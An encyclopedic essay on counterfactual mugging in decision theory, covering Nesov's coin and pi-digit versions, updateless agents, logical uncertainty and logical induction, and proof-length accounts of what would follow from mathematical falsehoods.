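# Counterfactual Mugging on a Digit of Pi

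## The original coin toss and uncertainty about mathematics

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A predictor, conventionally called Omega, forecasts choices reliably and never lies. It asks an agent for a small payment because a coin fell one way. Had the coin fallen the other way, Omega would have given the agent a large reward, but only if the agent is one who pays when asked. A later variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some remote digit of pi is even. That fact could never have been otherwise, but an agent who hasn't worked it out seems to be in the same position as a gambler before a coin lands. A small literature, mostly forum posts, discusses whether the agent should act as the gambler would.

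### The offer

Vladimir Nesov (2009) gave the puzzle its standard amounts in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what the agent would have done after tails even when the coin lands heads and it never asks.

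Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Nothing else in the world changes if the agent hands over the money. The deal is unique and the agent will never see Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worthless. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, meaning it lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Otherwise, an agent might pay for the sake of a twin in another world who does collect the $10,000.

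Nesov may not have been the first to have the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the forum, at first tentatively credited it to Gary Drescher. Drescher's book *Good and Real* argues for giving up $1,000 in a related puzzle even after learning that the larger prize is missing. Drescher said that the two cases were similar and that Nesov's was cleaner. A commenter on Nesov's post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and takes it to show that Korff, later an assistant professor at Georgia State, had come up with the same case.

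### Before the toss and after it

The agent's only choice comes after tails, so there are two ways to be: someone who pays when asked, or someone who refuses.

| | Heads (reward case) | Tails (asking case) | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuses when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. So before the toss it is better to be a payer, but after tails it is better to keep the money. The amounts and the agent's wishes are the same in both columns, and only the weight on heads changes, from one half to zero.

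Let p be the probability of the reward case. Paying is worth it when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100,

which rearranges to 10,100 × p > 100, or p > 1/101, a little under 1%. An agent who is 95% sure of tails should still want to be a payer, since 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 comes to $405. The lopsided amounts are useful because money and its worth to a person don't rise in step, and a bet this generous survives a good deal of discounting. They also narrow the disagreement. Nearly any doubt about the coin is enough to justify paying, so what remains in dispute is whether an agent with no doubt left may go on using the probability it had earlier.

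To *update* is to revise one's probabilities after learning something. An agent that updates on Omega's announcement sets p to 0, finds it below 1/101, and refuses. The alternative is to choose a *policy*, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines as a map from observations to actions. The two policies in the table are "pay if told tails" and "refuse if told tails". An *updateless* agent picks the policy that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge, then keeps to it. It still believes that the coin came up tails, and it pays because its policy is to pay when told tails. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this method never does worse in expectation than updating. An agent choosing among policies can choose one that responds to every observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always copy an updateless one.

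People get a similar effect by *precommitment*, or binding themselves beforehand. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. If the coin lands tails, the agent then chooses between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an updating agent pays. But in his story the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign a contract. An updateless agent does not need the contract, because it does what it would have bound itself to do.

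Now suppose an updating agent does hear of the game a day early. It foresees that it will refuse to pay, which makes the game worth nothing to it, while a binding promise to pay would make the game worth $4,950. It should therefore accept any price below $4,950 to be bound to pay. Such an agent lacks *reflective consistency*, the property of having no reason to replace one's own way of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection to causal decision theory, on which an agent weighs only what its act causes. They add that self-modification doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that rewrites itself today on causal grounds corrects its behaviour toward predictors who study it from now on, but remains vulnerable to one who read its code yesterday.

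According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of causal decision theory refuse to pay, and so do followers of evidential decision theory, who treat their own acts as evidence about the world. Once the coin is known to have landed tails, paying $100 neither causes nor indicates anything good. Followers of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, do pay.

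### Should the agent pay?

Several commenters under Nesov's post argue that the expected-value calculation, which gives each outcome a probability of one half, no longer applies because the coin has already landed and there is no second round. One reply describes a different meeting, in which Omega apologises and says it would have handed over $10,000 but worked out that the agent would have refused to pay. According to the reply, anyone hearing this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked.

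I think that reply proves less than its defenders want. The refuser can accept every number in the table, and agree that it would have been better to be a payer, and still ask why that is a reason to hand over $100 now. An agent that cares only about outcomes that are still possible, given all it knows, can refuse without contradicting itself. But it has to accept that its earlier self would have paid to change it. That is a serious problem for someone designing an agent that will meet many predictors, and a much smaller one for a person already standing in front of Omega. In the comments to a follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov reports changing his mind a couple of times about the human case, because a human brain may really stop caring about the heads outcome once it learns the coin landed tails. He tentatively settled on trusting the theory.

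Intuitions about the case are poor evidence because they change with how it is described. According to LessWrong's definition page, Yudkowsky argues that most people say yes when Omega is a regular feature of the environment who makes such offers all the time. But in that world a payer collects $10,000 about every second meeting, so paying is an ordinary investment. Agreeing to pay there is weak evidence about what to do in a single offer after the toss has been lost.

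A more awkward objection is that the agent might meet a different predictor. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't simply reply that it has in fact met Omega, since it is not supposed to revise its policy based on who turned up. Another commenter offers a better reply: meeting Omega is far likelier than meeting Omega while a No-mega is also watching, so the policy for that situation should be chosen mostly with Omega in mind. This seems right, but it makes the updateless verdict depend on how the agent weighted the possibilities at the start. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant (2019)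 state in *Embedded Agency* that the updateless method makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the situations it may face.

### Not knowing a digit of pi

Nesov's coin is deterministic, so the probability of one half in his calculation reflects the agent's ignorance before the toss, not randomness in nature. His follow-up post therefore replaces the coin with the parity of the ten-thousandth digit of pi. A mathematical fact used this way is called a *logical coin*, and the resulting puzzle is called *logical counterfactual mugging*. An even digit gives the asking case and an odd digit gives the reward case.

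The agent faces *logical uncertainty*, which means it hasn't worked out whether a statement is true even though mathematics determines the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know everything about the set-up but be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and we haven't done the calculation. We could find the digit by reasoning alone, but not how the coin fell.

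Before calculating such a digit, nearly everyone gives it a 1/2 chance of being even. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the digit in place 10^100 and notes that most people assign about 1/10 to each of the ten possible values, which gives 1/2 for the five even ones. They do this even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are equally frequent in the long run. The usual justification is that, without better information, one's confidence in a claim should match how often similar claims turn out to be true. Mathematicians routinely reason this way. In Yuan's example, they give a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 near 10^100.

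Standard probability theory, taken strictly, doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In logic, an implication with a true conclusion holds whatever its premise, so "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7". As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, anyone certain that 1+1=2 must then be just as certain of the digit. The same goes for every theorem, and every false claim about a digit gets probability 0. In the logical version of Nesov's offer, if the digit is even, a perfect reasoner of the standard kind has p = 0 from the beginning, so being a payer is worth −$100 to it at every moment.

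The classic argument for the strict rules is that an agent whose probabilities break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookie who has calculated that a digit is even can sell a bet on "odd" at even money to an agent who doesn't know the digit. So, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an agent can be safe from every such bookie only by knowing every logical truth. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that give 1 to every arithmetical truth. No program can compute such probabilities either, since anything a program can compute is definable in arithmetic. When they require certainty only about provable statements, the probabilities become definable but remain uncomputable.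 A short program can find any single digit of pi given enough time, but no program can assign such probabilities to all statements.

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that meets a weaker requirement. Every day it posts a price for each mathematical statement, as if the statement were a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the price serves as the statement's probability. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. In the short form given by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*, the defining condition is that no trader who runs in polynomial time (a standard measure of feasible computation) and takes bounded risk can make unbounded profit against these prices. The inductor may therefore take a sure loss on a single bet, but not a pattern of losses that a fast trader could exploit forever. If it kept pricing "this digit is even" at 60 cents for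 later and later digits of pi, a trader could make unbounded profit by selling at that price again and again, so the price must approach 50 cents, assuming that no fast method predicts the digits. For the same reason, the inductor learns to price easily listed theorems near $1 long before the deductive process proves them. The prices converge over time, and their limits obey the ordinary laws of probability.

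An updateless agent facing a logical coin needs a *logical prior*, a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that it can hold fixed while it keeps computing. Early prices from a logical inductor are an obvious candidate, but the inductor's guarantees concern the long run and don't determine the price for a particular digit on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their 2016 algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. In the 2017 paper they leave open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, meaning what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Omega has to answer such a question when the digit is odd, because it must decide whether the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

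## The ten-thousandth digit of pi

Nesov published the pi version, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, in September 2009. In it, Omega tells the agent that it has just found out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, and because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. The other terms are the same as in the coin version, with an odd digit in place of heads.

Nesov has the digit right. Numberworld's *Pi*, which lists reference digits for checking calculations, gives 5256375678 as the ten digits ending at decimal place 10,000, so the digit is 8. If the leading 3 counted as the first digit, the ten-thousandth would be the 7 one place earlier, which would put the agent in the reward case.

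The post addresses an intuition that Nesov states as "the coin could land either way, but a logical truth couldn't be either way". Someone with this intuition might pay after losing a coin toss, because heads was a real possibility, but refuse to pay when the digit is even. They would see no reason to give up $100 for a payout in a world where the 10,000th digit is odd, because no such world exists.

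Nesov replies that people treat the coin the same way. The coin has landed tails, and nothing can make it heads now. When people ask what would have happened if it had landed heads, they change the coin's result in their picture of the situation and work forward from there. They can do the same with the digit. This reply requires some way to change a digit and work forward, and most of the post describes how Omega would do it.

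### Replacing one result in the program

Nesov switches to the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. That is odd, so Omega has to decide whether to hand over $10,000. Suppose the agent is a program that includes a procedure for calculating any digit of pi, and that its policy is to pay only if the digit is odd. In simplified form:

```
if parity_of_pi_digit(10001) == "odd":
    pay
```

This policy evades payment, since Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd. It still works if Omega predicts the agent by running the program unchanged. The procedure calculates a 5, the test returns "odd", and the program pays. Such a run can't show what the agent would do on finding an even digit, because the digit is odd.

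Nesov's Omega doesn't run the program as it stands. It finds the parity test, deletes it, writes "even" in its place, and runs what is left:

```
if "even" == "odd":
    pay
```

The condition fails, so the altered program doesn't pay and Omega keeps the $10,000. The table gives the earnings of each policy under Nesov's procedure and under an Omega that runs the program unchanged. The last column is the same for both because Omega simply asks for payment when the digit is even.

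| Policy | Digit is odd, Omega writes in "even" | Digit is odd, Omega runs the program unchanged | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if odd | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Pay only if even | +$10,000 | $0 | −$100 |

For an agent that gives each parity a probability of one half, always paying is worth $4,950 under either procedure. Paying only if the digit is odd is worth nothing under Nesov's procedure and $5,000 if Omega runs the program unchanged. In the unchanged case, the best policy is therefore to refuse whenever Omega asks, and there is no puzzle. Under Nesov's procedure, only the agent's response when its parity test comes out even matters, just as only the response to tails matters in the original game.

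One commenter asks what Omega would do with a program that contains the instruction "if a contradiction is provable, pay". The worry is that adding a false claim about a digit to ordinary arithmetic makes everything provable, including contradictions. Nesov replies that Omega adds no false claim. It replaces the procedure that calculates the digit with a 7, where pi has an 8, and the result is a valid program that differs from the original.

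A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a later post critical of reasoning about mathematical falsehoods, uses a broken vase to illustrate two ways of reasoning about counterfactuals. To work out whether the floor would be dry if the vase hadn't broken, one can add "the vase is whole" to everything one knows and look for a way to reason sensibly despite the contradiction. Or one can first delete "the vase is broken", along with anything that implies it, as Nesov's Omega does. The commenter prefers deletion, but accepts that someone has to choose what to delete, and that there are often several options, which can give different answers. The commenter is content to leave that choice to the designer. In Nesov's game, however, Omega makes the choice, and whether the agent gets the $10,000 depends on it.

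With a coin, it is easy to decide what Omega should change, because the program stores the result of the toss in one place and Omega can overwrite it. If the position of the digit is picked at random, Omega can change the position and leave the arithmetic alone. But the parity of a fixed digit comes out of a calculation, and Nesov admits that this calculation could be in obscure machine code with no line that corresponds to "parity". He answers that the agent's question determines what Omega should replace. An agent wondering what to do if the digit is even must be using something that represents the digit's parity, and Omega should replace that, wherever it is. In the comments he adds that knowledge of a remote digit is a good candidate for this kind of replacement because it is independent of most of what the agent knows.

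That is reasonable for a program with one digit procedure, but a program could calculate the digit twice, by unrelated formulas, and pay only if the results disagree. When the digit is even, the results agree and the program refuses Omega's request. When the digit is odd and Omega overwrites only one result, the altered program finds a disagreement and pays, so the original collects $10,000. At even odds this policy is worth $5,000, $50 more than always paying. Omega can defeat it by overwriting both results, and Nesov's rule of following the meaning implies that it should. But then Omega has to recognise every part of the program that bears on the digit, and Nesov gives no general method for finding those parts.

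### The agent as an altered copy

Another commenter, who describes an early version of updateless decision theory as their own work, thinks the agent should pay but sees no need to give up the intuition that a digit of pi couldn't have been different. In this view, the agent is unsure which program it is.

Suppose the agent runs its parity test and gets "even". The digit may be even, in which case the agent is the original program and Omega is waiting for its $100. Or the digit may be odd, in which case the agent is the altered copy that Omega is running to make its prediction, with the test replaced by the answer "even". The agent gets the same result in both cases, so it can't tell which one it is in and should act as if it didn't know the digit.

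If the agent gives each case a probability of one half, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did before the coin toss. But the agent no longer has to care about a world in which pi has a different digit. It pays because it may be the calculation that determines whether the original agent, in the real world, receives $10,000.

This is an attractive way to remove the impossible world, but it needs two assumptions that Nesov's account doesn't. The agent has to care about the original's money, since the copy never gets to spend any, and Omega has to make its prediction by running something that the agent could be. Suppose Omega instead reads the program, sees a line amounting to "if even, pay", and predicts payment without running anything. The payoffs are the same, but there is no copy, so an agent that knows Omega works this way and finds an even digit can conclude that it is the original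 and keep its $100. It will then regret being that kind of agent whenever the digit is odd. The altered-copy reading therefore makes the decision depend on a detail of Omega's method that doesn't affect the payoffs, whereas in Nesov's account an updateless agent chooses the policy with the best results however Omega makes its prediction. The commenter says only that it seems possible to extend updateless decision theory in this direction, and hasn't worked out the details.

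In a later reply, Nesov says he would now drop the distinction between uncertainty about mathematics and uncertainty about what one's own program will output. Knowing a formal system is much like having a program one can run, so an agent that hasn't calculated a digit is uncertain about the output of a part of itself. He objects to describing the agent as uncertain about its source code, because an agent can have its whole program and still not know what it will do, since even a simple calculation takes some steps. He also still rejects the intuition about digits. If the things that "could" happen are the ones an agent considers while deciding, then a mathematical truth it hasn't reached yet could turn out either way. He adds that he still has serious gaps in his understanding of the subject.

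Their disagreement is partly about the word "could". The commenter applies it to the world, where the digit has only one value, and Nesov applies it to the agent's deliberation, where both values are considered. Nesov's usage has the advantage of treating a coin that was always going to land tails and a digit that was always going to be 8 alike. But it doesn't explain why an agent should still give weight to a possibility after ruling it out, which the refuser also asked about the original coin.

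### "If it were even" and "if told it is even"

When the digit is odd, Omega might try to work out either what the agent would do if the digit were even or what the agent would do if told that the digit is even. The difference hardly matters for a coin, because an agent learns how a coin fell by being told or by looking. But an agent can also calculate a digit without receiving any message.

To find out what the agent would do if told the digit is even, Omega runs the agent's program, unaltered, with the message "the digit is even" as its input, and sees whether the program pays. The message is false, but giving a program a false message creates no mathematical contradiction. It also doesn't break Omega's rule against lying, because the message appears only inside Omega's own prediction. A commenter on Nesov's post says that, as with the physical coin, there is an objective answer, which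 can be found by running the program on a given input.

The digit being even is harder to make sense of. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 post about the same kind of offer, considers an agent that checks the digit before paying. The commenter says that when the digit is odd, it is undefined what this agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, because the check would have come out odd. If the agent doesn't check, the problem is well defined, since Omega can lie to it. One could instead ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned and returned "even", though the commenter objects that this asks the agent to doubt its mental faculties. Nesov's Omega does nearly this when it makes the agent's own test return the wrong result.

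The commenter who separated the two questions under Nesov's post also argues that, given an agent's program, there is no objective fact about what it would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Any answer Omega calculates is therefore more or less arbitrary and depends on how Omega is written. An agent that knew Omega's program, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself so that this particular Omega reached the profitable answer. The commenter concludes that if such offers count as a fair test, no way of deciding is reflectively consistent. This conclusion depends on letting Omega use any method at all. If Omega always works out what the agent would do if told that the digit is even, an agent that trusts the message and pays need not rewrite itself, though one that could calculate the digit could detect that the message was false.

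One attempt to define "if it were even" without an arbitrary choice, from the comments on the 2012 post, compares the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent's policy is always to pay. Then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" is provable, but so is "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because an implication with a false premise is always true. The first follows from the agent's program in a few lines. To prove the second, one has to calculate the digit, show that it is odd, and use the resulting contradiction. Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof. Another commenter objects that some digits might have very short proofs of their parity, so an agent could lose its reward because of a fact about pi that it could not control.

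*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes a different definition that failed. It scores theories, meaning complete and possibly contradictory sets of mathematical statements, by the probability that they pass a randomly chosen check for local consistency. A statement's score is the highest score of any theory containing it. Then "if A were true, B would be true" holds when "A and B" scores as high as A alone, which means that the most consistent way for A to be true also makes B true.

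The problem appears in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let A be those axioms and B the statement that they are consistent. The axioms can neither prove nor disprove B, so adding either B or its negation gives a consistent theory with a perfect score. The definition therefore implies that if the axioms were true, they would be consistent and they would also be inconsistent. Omega can't use a definition that allows both answers, because it needs to know whether the agent pays or refuses. The notes then weight proofs by length, much as the 2012 commenter suggested.

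*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that nobody has given a good account of what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, and that in a sense nobody could, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. A commenter there applies a similar thought to counterfactual mugging. Someone who doesn't believe in facts about what would have happened can accept that a given Omega makes its calculation in some particular way, while denying that there is a correct way to make it.

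The same commenter at first also doubted that there was a right answer about what an agent would do if told "even", because treating an agent as a function from observations to actions already assumes facts about what it would do given other observations. The post's author replied that when the observation is a sensory input, the program's output for that input is a mathematical fact, and the commenter agreed that this gets around the problem. So even people who doubt that "if it were even" has any right answer can agree on what a program does when told "even".

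But changing Omega's question doesn't remove every impossible world from the problem. An agent that has seen an even digit still has to consider the odd case to work out what its policy is worth. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* examines this in a version where the agent already knows that the relevant digit, the first digit of a fixed number, is 2. Omega shows the agent its program. If the first digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9 to an agent it predicts would have paid.

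Whether the agent pays or refuses, the digit is still 2, so paying just loses $10. To find any benefit, the agent has to imagine the digit being odd, and it can't rely on Omega's program to tell it about that world, because for all it knows Omega wouldn't exist there. Suppose it concludes that Omega would exist there and would be running the same program. In that world, Omega is imagining an even digit. If Omega's change to the digit exactly undoes the agent's, Omega ends up looking at the actual agent, whose choice decides whether Omega pays the $9. The post assumes that the two changes cancel out, but nothing guarantees it.

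The agent then has to decide how much weight to give the odd case, and neither imagined world can settle this, because the digit is certain in each. The post suggests using the probability the agent would have given if it hadn't known the answer. The first digits of many kinds of large numbers follow Benford's law, which favours small digits and makes an even first digit 39.11% likely. Paying is then worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57. If odd and even were equally likely, paying would lose 50 cents on average. This problem is hard to see with Nesov's lopsided amounts, because almost any weight on the odd case favours paying.

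## When the fact is as plain as 1+1=2

A commenter on Nesov's 2009 post asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or 0. All three numbers are even, so Omega asks for the $100 each time, and handing it over looks absurd. If Nesov would refuse, the commenter wanted to know what is special about a digit of pi. It can't be that the digit is hard to calculate, because Nesov seems to assume that the agent can calculate it in its head. If Nesov would pay, the commenter asked how he or Omega reasons about a case in which 0 is odd or 1 is even.

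Wei Dai later asked how much ignorance an agent should feign. If an agent should keep to a deal it would have accepted before learning the millionth digit of pi, Dai asked, what deal would it have accepted if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1+1=2? Someone who pays in the case of the millionth digit but refuses in the case of 1+1=2 has to explain the difference.

### Nobody was ever ignorant

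Perhaps paying only looks good from an earlier state of knowledge, and there is no such state for plain facts. Before the toss or the calculation, the agent gave the reward case a probability of one half, so *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the view that an agent too weak to work out the outcome should agree to pay. But anyone who understands what "0" and "even" mean already knows that 0 is even, so there was never a time when a policy of paying on that fact would have been worthwhile.

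A commenter on the 2012 post about logical probabilities argued that if the "coin" were as simple as 1=1, even an agent that weighs only what its acts cause would have worked it out in advance, and so would never have committed to pay. It is then unclear why an updateless agent should pay, since it is only meant to do what it would have committed to. Even in the argument that ends with an agent paying on 2+2=4, a program has to write its successor without knowing the answer.

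This explanation works well for the commenter's three numbers, but Dai's example of the first digit of pi is harder to explain. A child who has heard of pi but not its value may think the first digit is about as likely to be odd as even. Twenty years later, she knows that pi starts with 3 as surely as she knows anything in arithmetic. If her earlier ignorance is what counts, she should honour deals about the first digit of pi, and a classmate who learned the definition and the value in the same lesson should not.

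The same difficulty is clearer for a program. In Peano arithmetic, two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. Since 1 is the successor of 0, 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0, which is the successor of 1, which is 2. This derivation takes a few steps, so if the program's fixed starting point comes before all derivation, the program hasn't yet derived 1+1=2 at that point, though it may do so within perhaps a millionth of a second. This explanation therefore gives the expected answer only if the starting point is late enough for the program to have derived the plain facts. Someone has to choose that point, and the absurdity of paying in a mugging based on 1+1=2 is a reason not to choose the earliest one.

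### The odds are too long

Perhaps the agent did have some doubt about the plain fact, but too little. With Nesov's amounts, paying is worthwhile only if the reward case had a probability above 1/101. An agent that gives "1+1 is not 2" a probability of one in a million expects to lose $99.99 from a policy of paying, so it refuses. For a remote digit of pi, the probability is one half, far above 1/101. On this view, the 1+1=2 case differs only in having much worse odds.

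But Omega can offer more money. If the reward is R dollars and the probability of the reward case is p, paying is worthwhile when R exceeds 100 × (1 − p)/p.

| Probability that the fact is otherwise | Reward needed to justify paying $100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than $100 |
| 1 in 101 | more than $10,000 |
| 1 in a million | more than $99,999,900 |
| 1 in a trillion | more than about $100 trillion |

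For any nonzero probability, some reward is large enough to justify paying the $100. If long odds were the only reason to refuse, a rich enough Omega could reasonably expect the money even from someone who is sure that 1+1=2. Most people who find the original offer absurd would find this one just as absurd, so the odds can't be what bothers them.

One way to resist is to say that an agent's wants may have a ceiling. If no prize is worth more to the agent than a million times what it loses with the $100, then no offer can justify paying on a fact whose denial has a probability below about one in a million. This position is consistent, but it makes refusal depend on how much the agent wants rather than on arithmetic, and a greedier agent would have to pay.

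The other way is to set the probability to exactly zero, which no reward can overcome. Strict probability theory assigns zero probability to every mathematical falsehood, including false claims about remote digits, so the agent would refuse Nesov's original offer too. To treat the two cases differently, the agent needs a list of facts it treats as certain from the start, which includes 1+1=2 but not the 10,000th digit of pi. The arithmetic of bets doesn't determine which facts belong on the list.

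### What would follow if 1 were even

The commenter's second question was about Omega. When the number is 1, which is odd, Omega is supposed to give $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had 1 been even. Omega therefore has to determine what the agent would have done in that case, and there may be no answer.

If 1 is even and the sum of two even numbers is still even, then 2 is even, 3 is even because it is 2 + 1, and so is every later number. No odd numbers are left, so Omega's terms no longer describe two outcomes. If 0 is odd, every number must be both odd and even, because adding an odd number changes a number's parity but adding 0 leaves the number the same. One can drop the rules about sums instead, but then "even" no longer means what it meant in the offer. Changing the 10,000th digit of pi from 8 to 7 would change almost nothing else that an agent knows.

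A commenter in a later discussion proposed a version of the offer based on 1=0. Omega says that if 1=0 were true, it would have paid a billion dollars to anyone who would hand over $100 given that 1=1. Since 1=1, Omega asks for the $100. The commenter didn't trust this offer, because anything can be derived from 1=0, including that Omega would have paid every possible sum at once.

Still, people sometimes reason sensibly from a plain falsehood. In a discussion of proof lengths, one commenter considered the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 (the product is 3276). It seems to imply that 51 × 63 = 3063, which is 63 less. It doesn't seem to imply that some map needs five colours, although in ordinary logic it implies both. So the false equation has some meaningful consequences, at least for closely related equations.

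The content of such a supposition depends on the method of calculation, though. Another commenter under Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Ordinary long multiplication adds 10 × 3 and 3 × 3, which gives 30 + 8, or 38. In binary, one multiplies by 3 by adding a number to its double, so 13 + 26 gives 39 without using the altered fact. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?" He meant that a supposition of this kind is about a fact held somewhere in a particular system, and that the question has no answer unless a system is specified.

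### A difference of degree

Nesov used the same idea to answer the challenge about 0 and 1. He didn't accept a sharp line between digits of pi and plain arithmetic. The fall of a coin is the easiest fact to replace, and a remote digit is only a step harder. Whether 1 is even is much more "pervasive", in his word, so replacing it would be hard, and it isn't at all obvious how. He thought they disagreed because the commenter trusted the intuition that nobody can make 1 even in their mind, while Nesov trusted that a method that works for coins and digits extends to any fact, however pervasive.

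Pervasiveness is different from obviousness, and a short program shows how they come apart:

```
if is_even(0):
    pay
```

The program uses the obvious fact in only one place. Omega can write "false" there as easily as it can overwrite the parity of a digit, and the altered program won't pay. But the rest of the program's arithmetic still treats 0 as even, so Omega has tested a program with one wrong answer in it rather than one for which 0 is odd. With a remote digit, usually nothing else in the program depends on its parity, so one change is enough. This seems to be the best reason to treat obvious facts and remote digits differently, and it comes in degrees. But it gives no threshold, and it makes the verdict depend on how a particular mind stores its knowledge.

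The commenter thought the problem was more fundamental, since Omega's answer about the number 1 would depend on how Omega is built. One Omega might credit an agent with paying if its program has an even number of lines, while another might require an odd number. Since anything follows from "1 is even", each can validly derive its answer. No program can collect from both, so if these offers count as fair tests, no method of deciding is reflectively consistent.

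The obvious objection is that these offers are unfair tests, because they reward how a program is written rather than what it chooses. Any way of deciding fails if a predictor may punish it for its line count. But the commenter's argument applies to the 10,001st digit of pi as well as to the number 1, so rejecting every offer with an arbitrary what-if would also rule out Nesov's puzzle. Keeping his puzzle while rejecting the offer about the number 1 requires his claim that a digit can be replaced in a way that isn't arbitrary.

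The difficulty goes away if Omega only works out what the agent would do if told that the number is even, but then the agent no longer faces a hard choice. An agent told "1 is even, please pay $100" knows this is false. Omega doesn't lie to real agents, so the agent must be inside a prediction, where paying costs the real agent nothing. It can pay there and refuse when a real Omega asks for $100 because 0 is even.

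### Trusting the shorter proof

Under the proof-length rule, Omega believes whichever conclusion about the agent has the shorter proof. This would give a non-arbitrary answer for "if it were even" and would also explain why plain facts are different. A proof of the wrong conclusion has to refute the supposition first, so the rule gives a clear verdict only when that refutation is longer than the proof of what the agent does. The commenter who objected to the rule in 2012 suggested that the whole point of a logical coin might be that it must be harder to settle than simple statements about the agent.

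*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which came out of a later workshop, turns the comparison into a score between 0 and 1. A statement's score is the length of its shortest disproof divided by the combined length of its shortest proof and shortest disproof. A score near 1 for "the agent pays" means that the statement's shortest proof is much shorter than its shortest disproof.

The proof lengths in the next table are invented. Every agent in it always pays, and every supposition is false. Once Omega has refuted a supposition, it can derive any conclusion from that supposition in one more line.

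| False supposition | Lines to refute it | Lines to read payment off the program | Shortest proof of "pays" | Shortest proof of "refuses" | Score for "pays" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,001st digit of pi is even | 50,000 | 40 | 40 | 50,001 | 0.999 |
| The number of primes below 50 is even | 60 | 40 | 40 | 61 | 0.60 |
| 1 is even | 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The 10,001st digit of pi is even, with a more complicated agent | 50,000 | 200,000 | 50,001 | 50,001 | 0.50 |

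In the third row the contradiction is so close that both conclusions follow from it in four lines. An agent that always refuses would get the same two four-line derivations and the same 0.50. Any rule Omega has for breaking ties will treat a payer and a refuser alike, so being a payer can't earn the agent anything. This makes precise the complaint that the what-if has no content. The objection that defeated the argument from long odds doesn't work here, because raising the reward doesn't help an agent whose choice has no effect on whether it gets the reward.

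*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* makes the general point that a quick contradiction keeps every score away from 0 and 1. With a three-line refutation and the counting above, no proof or disproof needs more than four lines, so all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The post suggests this may be a virtue. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is presumably very long, and a mathematician could describe fairly confidently what mathematics would be like if the theorem were false. It is much harder to do that for a falsehood that can be refuted in a few lines.

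The post also gives an example that the score doesn't fit. Before the discovery of Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently about sets from axioms that lead quickly to a contradiction. They could do this because nobody had noticed the contradiction. What seems absurd to someone depends on which proofs they have found, and the length of a proof doesn't measure that.

### An agent penalised for a fact about pi

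The 2012 objection, that an agent could lose its reward because some digit has a short proof, depends on that difference. Suppose the parity of some remote digit has a 30-line proof that nobody knows. An agent whose payment takes 40 lines to prove knows no more about this digit than about any other, and is just as willing to pay. For other digits the comparison favours the agent and it collects $10,000. For this one Omega finds a tie, and the agent may get nothing. The agent might be unable to write itself so that its payment can be proved in fewer than 30 lines.

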